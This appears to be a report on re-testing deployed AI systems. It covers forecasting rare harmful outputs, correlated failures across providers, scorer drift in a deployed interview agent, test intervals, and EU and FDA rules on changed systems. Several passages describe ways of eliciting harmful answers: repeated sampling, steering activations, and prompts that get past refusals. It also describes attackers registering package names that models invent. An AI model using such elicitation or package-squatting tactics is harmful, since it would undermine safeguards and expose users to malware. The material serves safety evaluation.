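- *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one bad output when each query gets one answer, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

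Aggregate risk can be high even if the risk from each query is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is about 63%.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, used them to forecast the worst-query risk for separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecasts with the measured values. They tested two Claude models and their base models. The alternative log-normal method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

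| Forecast | Average error, straight-line method | Average error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight-line forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 queries to predict the risk for 90,000. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

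Some forecasts were wrong by much more than the average. If 72% were wrong by at most one order of magnitude and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. An evaluator should treat a single forecast as a rough warning and repeat it with several test sets.

Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In three cases out of four, the forecasts were right about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

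The method holds the instance fixed and assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. It therefore extends a new-input re-test to more queries, but doesn't apply to the next model. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. Their simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, whereas a popular service receives billions of queries.

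#### Where the line bends

The most direct critique is *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats. It defined risk as the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models tested.

They split the error into parts:

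forecast − actual = noise + curvature − missing kinds of input

The noise comes from using only a few top scores and usually makes the forecast too high. Curvature arises when the tail is not straight, and can make the forecast too high or too low. The last term appears when deployment includes a rare, risky kind of input that the test set missed, and it always makes the forecast too low. For example, if one prompt in a hundred million gets past a model's refusals, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. This can happen even if the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. If the common inputs provide little information about the rare ones, no method of extrapolation can correct the error.

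The shape of the tail is a property of the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast is accurate. In a game where a model has to guard a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the fine-tuning reduced it by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. But the fine-tuned model is a new instance, so the evaluator has to repeat the other tests. If fine-tuning can change the tail this much, a forecast for one version is also weak evidence about the next version.

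#### Better estimates of small probabilities

Other recent work improves the first step, estimating p. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how much repeated sampling reveals. It tests five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 sampled answers.

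*Importance sampling* reduces the number of samples needed. Here, it involves altering the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampling from the altered model, and weighting each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. On average, the weighted results give the original model's true rate. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it through an ordinary API.

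Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking wording changes can shift a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to risk in deployment. They had more success when they combined many estimates to forecast average and worst-case risk for unseen requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimator, whose results could be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

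*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in closed models. The method keeps the most extreme share of a sample, generates similar prompts, and repeats. Multiplying the shares gives the probability of the final stage, so four stages that each keep 10% reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Estimating the probability of extremely long answers took as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of distribution. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the estimates as deployment rates.

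Re-tests on real traffic avoid that problem but can miss rare failures. In OpenAI's simulated deployments, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 comparisons. But Williams and colleagues put the limit for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a one in ten chance of including a catastrophe that happens once in ten million, and they acknowledge that it would probably miss it.

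### Failures that providers share

The billing company could reduce its dependence on one instance by using a second provider's model as a backup. The backup helps less if the two models fail on the same questions.

Suppose each model fails on 2% of questions and a perfect checker sends every failure to the other model. If the failures are independent, both models fail on 0.02² = 0.04% of questions, or 400 in a million. If the failures have a correlation of 0.4, both fail on

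0.02² + 0.4 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.82%

of questions, or about 8,200 in a million. The backup then corrects 59% of the failures instead of 98%.

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.38 on a hard test and 0.46 on a mix of easier ones.

#### How alike the errors are

Researchers call this similarity *algorithmic monoculture*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice for each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because everyone makes the same mistakes.

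*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong options. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even from different companies. If that pattern continues, a buyer who chooses only among the best models gets less diversity than the number of providers suggests.

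Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute what such figures mean. Models may agree because some questions are hard for all of them. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement shrank greatly and in some cases became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the method attributed shared errors to question difficulty and found almost no excess agreement. The excess agreement reappeared when they added models from other companies. They conclude that any measure of monoculture depends on the choice of baseline and set of models.

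The same caution applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Good forecasters who work independently also have correlated errors, because a surprising event makes all of them wrong at once.

This dispute matters for explaining the agreement but much less for deployment risk. If the billing assistant and its backup both get a confusing tariff wrong, the customer gets a wrong answer whether the cause is shared training data or a hard question. To judge a backup's value, an evaluator should therefore measure how often the two systems fail together on the company's own questions, without correcting for difficulty.

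#### When every model fails

Correlations between pairs of models' failures don't determine how often a larger group fails together. If three models each fail on half of all questions, with no correlation between any two, all three could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 25% of questions. Full independence would imply 12.5%.

Chen measured the joint failure rate directly. On 330 competition mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard model based on pairwise correlations predicted. No system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or by routing questions, can score above 94.8% on those problems. The 5.2% estimate depends on only 17 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail, so someone should check those 17 problems by hand.

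Shared failures can also give an attacker a single target. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five models from four providers for code and looked for references to software packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name and fill the package with malware. All five models invented the same 104 names. In an earlier study of 16 models, which Churilov cites, 81% of invented names were not shared between models. But an attacker would prefer the shared names, because one malicious package could reach customers of all four providers.

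#### Choosing a second model

The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they will fail differently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by different models often fail on the same inputs, especially unusual ones, although some pairs of models are much less alike than others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent, and recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a provider updates a model.

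Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for an easier way to predict which models fail together. They measured how well a compression program can shorten two models' answers together, which reveals shared patterns in the text. Across 38 models, chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers was 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar. The relationship is modest, so the measure could help a company shortlist backup models but can't replace a joint test on the company's own questions.

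#### Many customers, one failure

Insurers face the problem on a larger scale. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies and pays out whenever an assistant's failure rate exceeds 5%, which is true of 3.9% of instances drawn from Beta(2, 98). If each company has an independently drawn instance, the insurer can expect about 39 claims, with a standard deviation of six. If all the companies use the same instance in the same way, there is a 96% chance of no claims and a 4% chance of 1,000 claims at once. The expected number of claims is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs larger reserves in the second to cover the possibility of 1,000 claims.

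Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a failure in a widely used model, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. In a study, the insurance economist Martin Eling likewise counts failures that hit many organisations at once among the hardest AI risks to insure, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*.

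Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulated tests of how likely errors are. Such a test can estimate one instance's failure rate. To estimate how many claims could arrive at once, the insurer also needs to know which clients share an instance and how often different providers' models fail on the same inputs.

### Is the new-instance prediction too wide to use?

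A manager might object that a range from 3,600 to 47,000 failures is useless for deciding whether to keep the current assistant. For that decision the objection is right. The range describes an instance that nobody has tested, and the company can narrow it by testing the one it has:

| What the company knows about the instance | Expected failures in a million queries | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
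| Only the population, Beta(2, 98) | 20,000 | 13,900 |
| 5 failures on 500 inputs | 11,700 | 4,400 |
| 50 failures on 5,000 inputs | 10,200 | 1,400 |

With 5,000 inputs, the manager can almost ignore the population and use the new-input prediction.

The wide range is the correct forecast when the instance is about to change. If the vendor retrains the model by the same process and installs each new version automatically, the figures for the old instance no longer apply, and there is a 9% chance that the new one fails on more than 4% of queries.

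The width is also a reason to deploy in stages. The company could send the new instance only the first 10,000 queries, score the answers, and keep the old version ready. If the true failure rate is 4%, the estimate from this sample will have a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. The company would then find out about a bad draw after roughly 400 failures instead of 40,000.

A harder version of the objection is that a company that has seen only one or two instances has to assume a population, and Beta(2, 98) may be badly wrong. If so, no decision should rest on the exact figures. The argument for testing each new instance before full release still holds, because it requires only that instances might differ by more than the company can tolerate. The study of 150 models found such differences in which prompts got past a model's safety training, at least for small models.

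### Matching the question to the re-test

People with different responsibilities need different schemes, and one person may need more than one. A regulator who approves a single model needs a new-input re-test of that model, but a regulator who lets a developer release later versions without approval is relying on the training process. The table gives a typical question for each person and a mistake caused by using the wrong scheme.

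| Who is asking | Question | Suitable re-test | Wrong inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Will the assistant keep answering my usual questions correctly? | Repeat-run, on the user's own questions | "It passes 98% of its tests, so I will see a bad answer about once in 50 questions." It may fail on this user's questions every time. |
| Deployer | How many failures should we expect among next month's customers? | New-input, on the instance in service | "It still passes all the old questions, so new customers are safe." |
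| Developer | Does our training method reliably produce acceptable models? | New-instance, on new inputs | "This model passed 100,000 questions, so the method works." That is still a sample of one model. |
| Regulator | Can this developer release retrained versions without a new approval? | New-instance, on new inputs, for versions from the same process | "We approved the last version, so the next one is covered." |
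| Insurer | How many of our clients could claim at the same time? | New-instance, plus a joint test of the providers' models on the same inputs | "We insure 1,000 companies, so we hold 1,000 independent risks." |

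## How long a test result lasts and what triggers a new test

The billing assistant scored 90% in spring. By autumn, its instructions, documents and customers may all have changed a little, and the score becomes a weaker guide to its current performance every week. The evaluator needs to know how fast results go out of date and which events call for a new test straight away.

### Five months of scores for one agent

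In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) measured how quickly test results went out of date for Zara, an AI agent in daily use that conducts job interviews by video call for the recruitment company micro1. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 roughly fortnightly batches. They used nine groups of checks, including conversation structure, delays, and whether sound and picture stayed in sync. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into an index and measured changes in standard deviations (SD) of that index across recordings. Reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session.

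The agent's raw scores hardly improved, rising by 0.002 SD per month. After a correction for who did the scoring, the index rose by 0.53 SD over the period, with a standard error of 0.07.

### When a new scorer looks like a change in the system

One reviewer scored all the recordings until 21 May, when a second reviewer joined and began scoring about half of each batch. Within the same batches, his scores averaged 0.79 SD below hers. He scored 43% of the batch of 10 August, which lowered that batch's average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 SD. Between 9 May and 10 August, the agent improved by 0.48 SD on the corrected scale, but the raw average rose by only 0.13 SD.

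The billing assistant's score could fall for the same reason. Suppose one scorer would pass 90% of its answers and a stricter one 82%. The first scores the whole spring test, and each scores half of the autumn test. The score drops from 90% to 86%, although the assistant has not changed.

In general,

batch average = quality of the system + sum over scorers of (share of the batch × that scorer's leniency) + noise

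so any change in the shares looks like a change in quality. Overlapping scorers make it possible to correct for this:

1. Divide each batch between the scorers at random, so that their shares are equally difficult on average.
2. Compare the scorers' averages within a batch. They scored the same system in the same period, so the gap estimates the difference in leniency.
3. Convert all scores to one scorer's scale, then compare the batches.

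The correction works only if at least one scorer took part in both batches, or if a chain of shared batches links the scorers. If the company replaces all its scorers at once and keeps no old outputs to rescore, nobody can tell whether a change in scores came from the new scorers or from the system.

Having both scorers judge some of the same answers is a more efficient way to estimate the gap between them. If each of the two billing scorers judges a different 100 answers, the estimated gap has a standard error of 4.9 points. If both judge the same 100 and disagree only on eight, which the stricter one fails and the other passes, the standard error is 2.7 points.

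One correction per scorer may not be enough. Zara's second reviewer was 1.40 SD stricter than the first about delays, but only 0.13 SD stricter about conversation structure. The two agreed on whether the video had frozen, which takes less judgement than deciding whether a pause was too long. Within the same batches, the second reviewer flagged critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often than the first. Zhang and Esposito therefore recommend correcting each group of checks separately.

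The correction also assumes that each reviewer's leniency stays constant. The gap between the two reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 SD across nine batches, which is more than chance would explain. Zhang and Esposito consider the correction good enough for trends over months but not for judging a single batch. The improvement doesn't depend on the correction, because the first reviewer's scores alone show a similar trend (0.124 SD per month, compared with 0.102 after the correction).

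If both reviewers had become more lenient, the agent would seem to have improved. An evaluator can check for this by mixing stored outputs from the first test into later batches without telling the reviewers.

### Error from model judges

A new version of a model judge can shift scores in the same way as a new reviewer. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. In one test, three judge models rated the safety of 141 responses from four other models, using several wordings of the judging instructions. The variance of the average safety score came mainly from these sources:

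| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording of the instructions | 12.4% |

Adding test questions does not reduce the first or last of these. The usual standard error leaves both out, and in Messing's applications to safety and political ideology it was 53% to 70% smaller than the correct one. Averaging over three judges and three wordings cut the standard error of the safety score by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design cost 120 times as much and reduced it by only a further 5%.

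How much of this variance to include in the pass mark for a re-test depends on whether the judge stays the same. If the same version of the judge scores both tests, its general leniency cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. If the judge changes, the difference in leniency stays in the result, however many questions the test has, unless the evaluator rescores the stored outputs.

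Consistent judging is not necessarily correct judging. Messing points out that finding the most accurate judge requires known answers or human labels.

### How fast a result goes out of date

Zhang and Esposito treat the agent's quality as a hidden state that drifts over time and that the company can see only through noisy scores. Logged updates shift the state on known dates. Between updates, it moves each week by a random amount with an average of zero and a variance of q. If P is the variance of the estimate just after a test, then s weeks later it is

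P + q × s

For Zara, the movement that logged updates could not explain had a standard deviation of 0.086 SD per week, so q is 0.086² = 0.0074. P was about 0.003. Four weeks after a test, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(0.003 + 4 × 0.0074) = 0.18. After about five weeks it reaches 0.20, the largest change in the index that the study found around any logged update. From then on, the company could not tell whether a change that large had happened since the last test.

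A test result can still have value after five weeks, because how long it lasts depends on the size of change that matters to the company. If only changes of at least 0.30 SD mattered, the result would last about 12 weeks.

The five-week estimate is also imprecise, because fourteen batches give only a rough value for q. Its 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks. The drift was not steady either. The index jumped in late May, and no logged update to production explains the jump. Once Zhang and Esposito allowed for it, the remaining movement between updates was consistent with zero. The five-week figure therefore averages over long stable periods and one sudden change, so a particular result might stay accurate for months or be wrong the next day.

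They could not determine the cause of the jump. The company may have changed a setting that its code records don't cover, or the model's provider may have changed what it served under a fixed name, which an identity test could have detected. The mix of candidates may also have changed, since the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May. The recordings don't include information about the job or the candidate, so q may include changes in the inputs as well as the agent.

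Drift matters when setting a pass mark. Suppose the billing assistant's pass rate drifts by 0.5 points a week, so that q is 0.25 squared points. Over 26 weeks, drift adds 6.5 squared points to the variance, and the standard deviation of the difference between two tests, each on 200 new questions, rises from 3.0 to 3.9 points. A manager forecasting the autumn score should use 3.9, but an evaluator checking whether the assistant has changed should use 3.0, because the larger figure already allows for change.

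The index can also improve while critical failures become more common. Around an update in April, the index rose by 0.20 SD and the critical-failure rate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Some of those failures may come from a fault in the recording system rather than in the agent. Either way, a company that tracked only the index would have missed the increase in recorded critical failures, so each serious kind of failure needs its own drift rate.

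### Choosing the interval between tests

Testing less often saves money but means acting on older results. Let c be the cost of one test and h the number of weeks between tests. Let κ be the weekly cost of uncertainty, in dollars per squared point. The cost model squares the error because a large misjudgement of quality leads to much worse decisions than a small one.

If each test is precise, the variance grows from about zero to qh before the next one, so it averages qh/2. The average weekly cost is

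c/h + κqh/2

This cost is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives the best interval:

h = √(2c/(κq))

Suppose a test of the billing assistant uses 5,000 new questions and costs $800, each squared point of uncertainty costs $100 a week, and q is 0.25. The best interval between tests is then √(1,600/25) = 8 weeks.

| Weeks between tests | Testing, per week | Outdated results, per week | Total |
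|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $200 | $50 | $250 |
| 8 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| 16 | $50 | $200 | $250 |

The company doesn't need to know these costs exactly, because an interval half or twice as long as the best one raises the total cost by only a quarter. If the weekly drift doubled from 0.5 to 1 point, q would quadruple and the best interval would fall to four weeks.

The short formula works only if a test's sampling variance is small compared with the drift between tests. Here, the sampling variance is 0.18 squared points and the drift over eight weeks is 2. If the $800 paid for 200 questions scored by hand, the sampling variance would be 4.5. The company would then need the full formula for the weekly cost, where R is the sampling variance:

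c/h + (κ/2) × √((qh)² + 4qhR)

This cost is lowest at about 5.7 weeks, because a company with noisier tests gains more from repeating them.

Zhang and Esposito did not calculate a best interval for Zara because they did not know the costs. They show that evaluation has no value if the company can't act on the findings. At micro1, new findings arrived every two weeks, but the live agent was updated only three times in five months. Final scores took about a week or longer for half of the recordings in a batch, so the evaluator should count a result's age from the date of the interviews.

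Zara's largest unexplained change came suddenly, so testing on a fixed schedule is not enough. A known update, a failed identity test or a clear change in the kinds of questions customers ask should each trigger a test before the next scheduled one.

### Support tickets as an outside check

Zhang and Esposito compared the scores with complaints, which don't depend on the reviewers. From May to September 2026, they counted support tickets about interviews and divided that count by the number of tickets about technical issues in the same system. The technical tickets served as a control because the same users filed both kinds, and a change in how staff handled tickets would probably affect both. The ratio fell by about 10% a month. Interview tickets per interview also fell, by about 7% a month.

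The tickets support the direction of the improvement but are weak evidence of its size. The number of interviews roughly doubled without a matching rise in interview tickets, though the number of tickets did not clearly fall. Only some people who have a bad interview complain, and that share may have changed as more candidates came from outside the company's referral network. Both series also moved fairly steadily, so any other series with a steady trend would seem to agree with them.

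The study also can't show that the evaluation programme caused the improvement, because it has no comparison group. Testing the agent for only some customers would not have provided one, since a repair to a shared agent reaches every customer. Zhang and Esposito suggest that a company instead vary how intensively it evaluates over time and record which finding prompted each change.

The reviewers' average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 on a version of Zara that the company had not yet released, while the scores on the nine groups of checks barely changed. A test can therefore miss a serious decline if scorers record only the items its designers thought of at the start. Asking scorers for an overall judgement as well takes little effort and can reveal gaps in the checklist.

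### After a known update

An update creates a new instance that usually differs from the last on purpose. The evaluator wants to know what improved, what broke, and whether the new version suits current customers. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating deployed systems, recommends testing every update on two sets of requests: a regression set that stays the same from version to version, and a fresh set that reflects how requests have changed.

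| Regression set | Fresh set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Score holds | The update broke some things that used to work. |
| Score holds | Score falls | Customers now ask different questions, or developers have tuned the system to the regression set. |
| Score falls | Score falls | The update made the system worse in general. |

For the second row, running the old version on the fresh set as well helps to show whether the new questions are simply harder.

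The regression set should include serious cases even if customers rarely send them. Abbas and colleagues note that a change made to save computing power may barely affect average accuracy but still do harm if the new errors fall on those cases.

#### The share of requests whose outcome changes

Abbas and colleagues also propose measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions. An outcome is a type of response, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. A changed outcome may be an improvement, so they use the share to find requests that need inspection. The share doesn't include changes in an answer's content, so the evaluator has to score correctness separately. For example, if the assistant still answers a refund question but now gives the wrong deadline, the outcome is the same.

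The share is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two runs of the same version can also differ. Take pass or fail as the outcome, and let p and p′ be the old and new versions' chances of passing a request. The probability that the two versions get different outcomes is

p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′) + (p − p′)²

Two runs of the old version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the new version disagree with probability 2p′(1 − p′). The first two terms on the right are the average of these two rates, and only the last term comes from the difference between the versions.

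The original billing assistant passes each of 20 questions half the time and always gets the same result on the other 180. Two runs of that assistant disagree on ten questions on average, or 5%. An update that changes nothing would therefore seem to change 5% of outcomes on average, and 14 or more outcomes would change about 6% of the time. If the update makes the assistant always fail eight questions that it used to always pass, the expected share rises to 9%, of which only four percentage points come from the update.

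If an assistant has a 10% chance of failing any question, an average of 18% of its outcomes will differ between two runs of the same test, even if the assistant hasn't changed. So if 18% of outcomes changed after an update, the update might have had no effect.

Subtracting the baseline can also make a harmful update look minor. Suppose the old version passes every question and the new one fails each question 10% of the time. The two versions then disagree on 10% of questions. The baseline is the average rate at which each version disagrees with itself between two runs, which is (0% + 18%)/2 = 9%. The excess is one percentage point, although the pass rate has fallen by ten. The evaluator should therefore report the pass rates as well.

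To measure the baseline, the evaluator needs to run each version on the regression set at least twice, and to finish running the old version before the provider withdraws it.

### What current rules count as the same system

Regulators also have to decide when a changed system needs a new assessment. Their definitions of "the same system" differ from the statistical definition of an instance, and under some of them a system can still count as the same after its weights change.

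#### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets those requirements. The act defines a *substantial modification* as a later change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The quotation comes from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the act as amended in July 2026.

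According to *Recital 128* in the preamble to the EU AI Act, a high-risk system counts as new and should undergo a new conformity assessment if its purpose changes or if another change may affect its compliance. A system that keeps learning in use does not count as new if the provider determined the resulting changes in advance and the first assessment covered them.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Slaughter and May give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. High-risk systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

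Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, shows that the definition of a substantial modification can be hard to apply. In one example, the vendor of a tool that ranks job applicants replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update. Schnurr observes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment.

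A conformity assessment covers future instances of a system that result from anticipated changes. This implies a new-instance scheme, in which tests of the first version are weak evidence unless the provider also tests later versions. After a substantial modification, the scheme starts again with a first test.

A system can also become less reliable without being modified. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to rate patients' risk before surgery and another to trigger ward alarms based partly on those ratings. The vendor of the rating system recalibrates it under a plan that the original assessment covered. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. In statistical terms, the alarm system is the same instance with inputs from a new population, so the hospital should give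 it a new-input re-test.

The definition also depends on somebody knowing about the change. Nothing in the company's log of production updates explained the jump in Zara's scores in late May. The act separately defines *post-market monitoring*, in which providers collect and review experience from real use to see whether they need to correct anything. This monitoring resembles a new-input re-test and could reveal an unannounced change.

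#### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to providers of models with systemic risk and not to AI systems built on them. It describes evaluation as integral to a model's whole life and calls for continuous assessment of whether safeguards work. Providers may follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

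Continuous assessment suggests re-testing the current model on new inputs and testing each new version separately. But the chapter applies to the model, so its evaluations may miss faults that come from a customer's own set-up. If the billing company rewrites its assistant's instructions, the model is still the same under the code, but the company has a new instance to test.

#### Medical devices in the US

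The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers describe future changes to AI-enabled medical devices in a *predetermined change control plan*. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should include a description of the intended modifications, a modification protocol that sets out the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an impact assessment that covers their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan when the manufacturer applies to market the device, so the manufacturer doesn't have to apply again for each modification in the plan. The National Law Review dates the final guidance to 18 August 2025.

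This approach resembles a new-instance scheme because the agency reviews the process that will produce later versions. The manufacturer must also validate each version by the agreed method, so approval doesn't depend only on the first device. For the re-test to be fair, the plan should specify the inputs, the scorer and the pass mark before the manufacturer retrains the model.

#### Comparing the triggers

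| Rule | What can change without a new approval or assessment | Replication scheme it implies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Changes that the first assessment foresaw | New-instance for foreseen changes, and a first test after a substantial modification |
| EU code of practice | Not applicable, because evaluation continues throughout the model's life | New-input for the current model, with a separate test of each new version |
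| FDA change control plan | Modifications that the approved plan describes | New-instance, with each version validated by the agreed method |

A regulator could also require tests on fixed dates, such as an annual audit. Nobody would have to notice a change first, but a year may be too long. If Zara's quality kept drifting at the estimated rate, the standard deviation of the estimate after 52 weeks would be √(0.003 + 52 × 0.0074) = 0.62 SD, which is more than the whole improvement over the five months of the study. The estimate of q is too rough to rely on that exact figure, but such an agent would need additional tests between annual audits.
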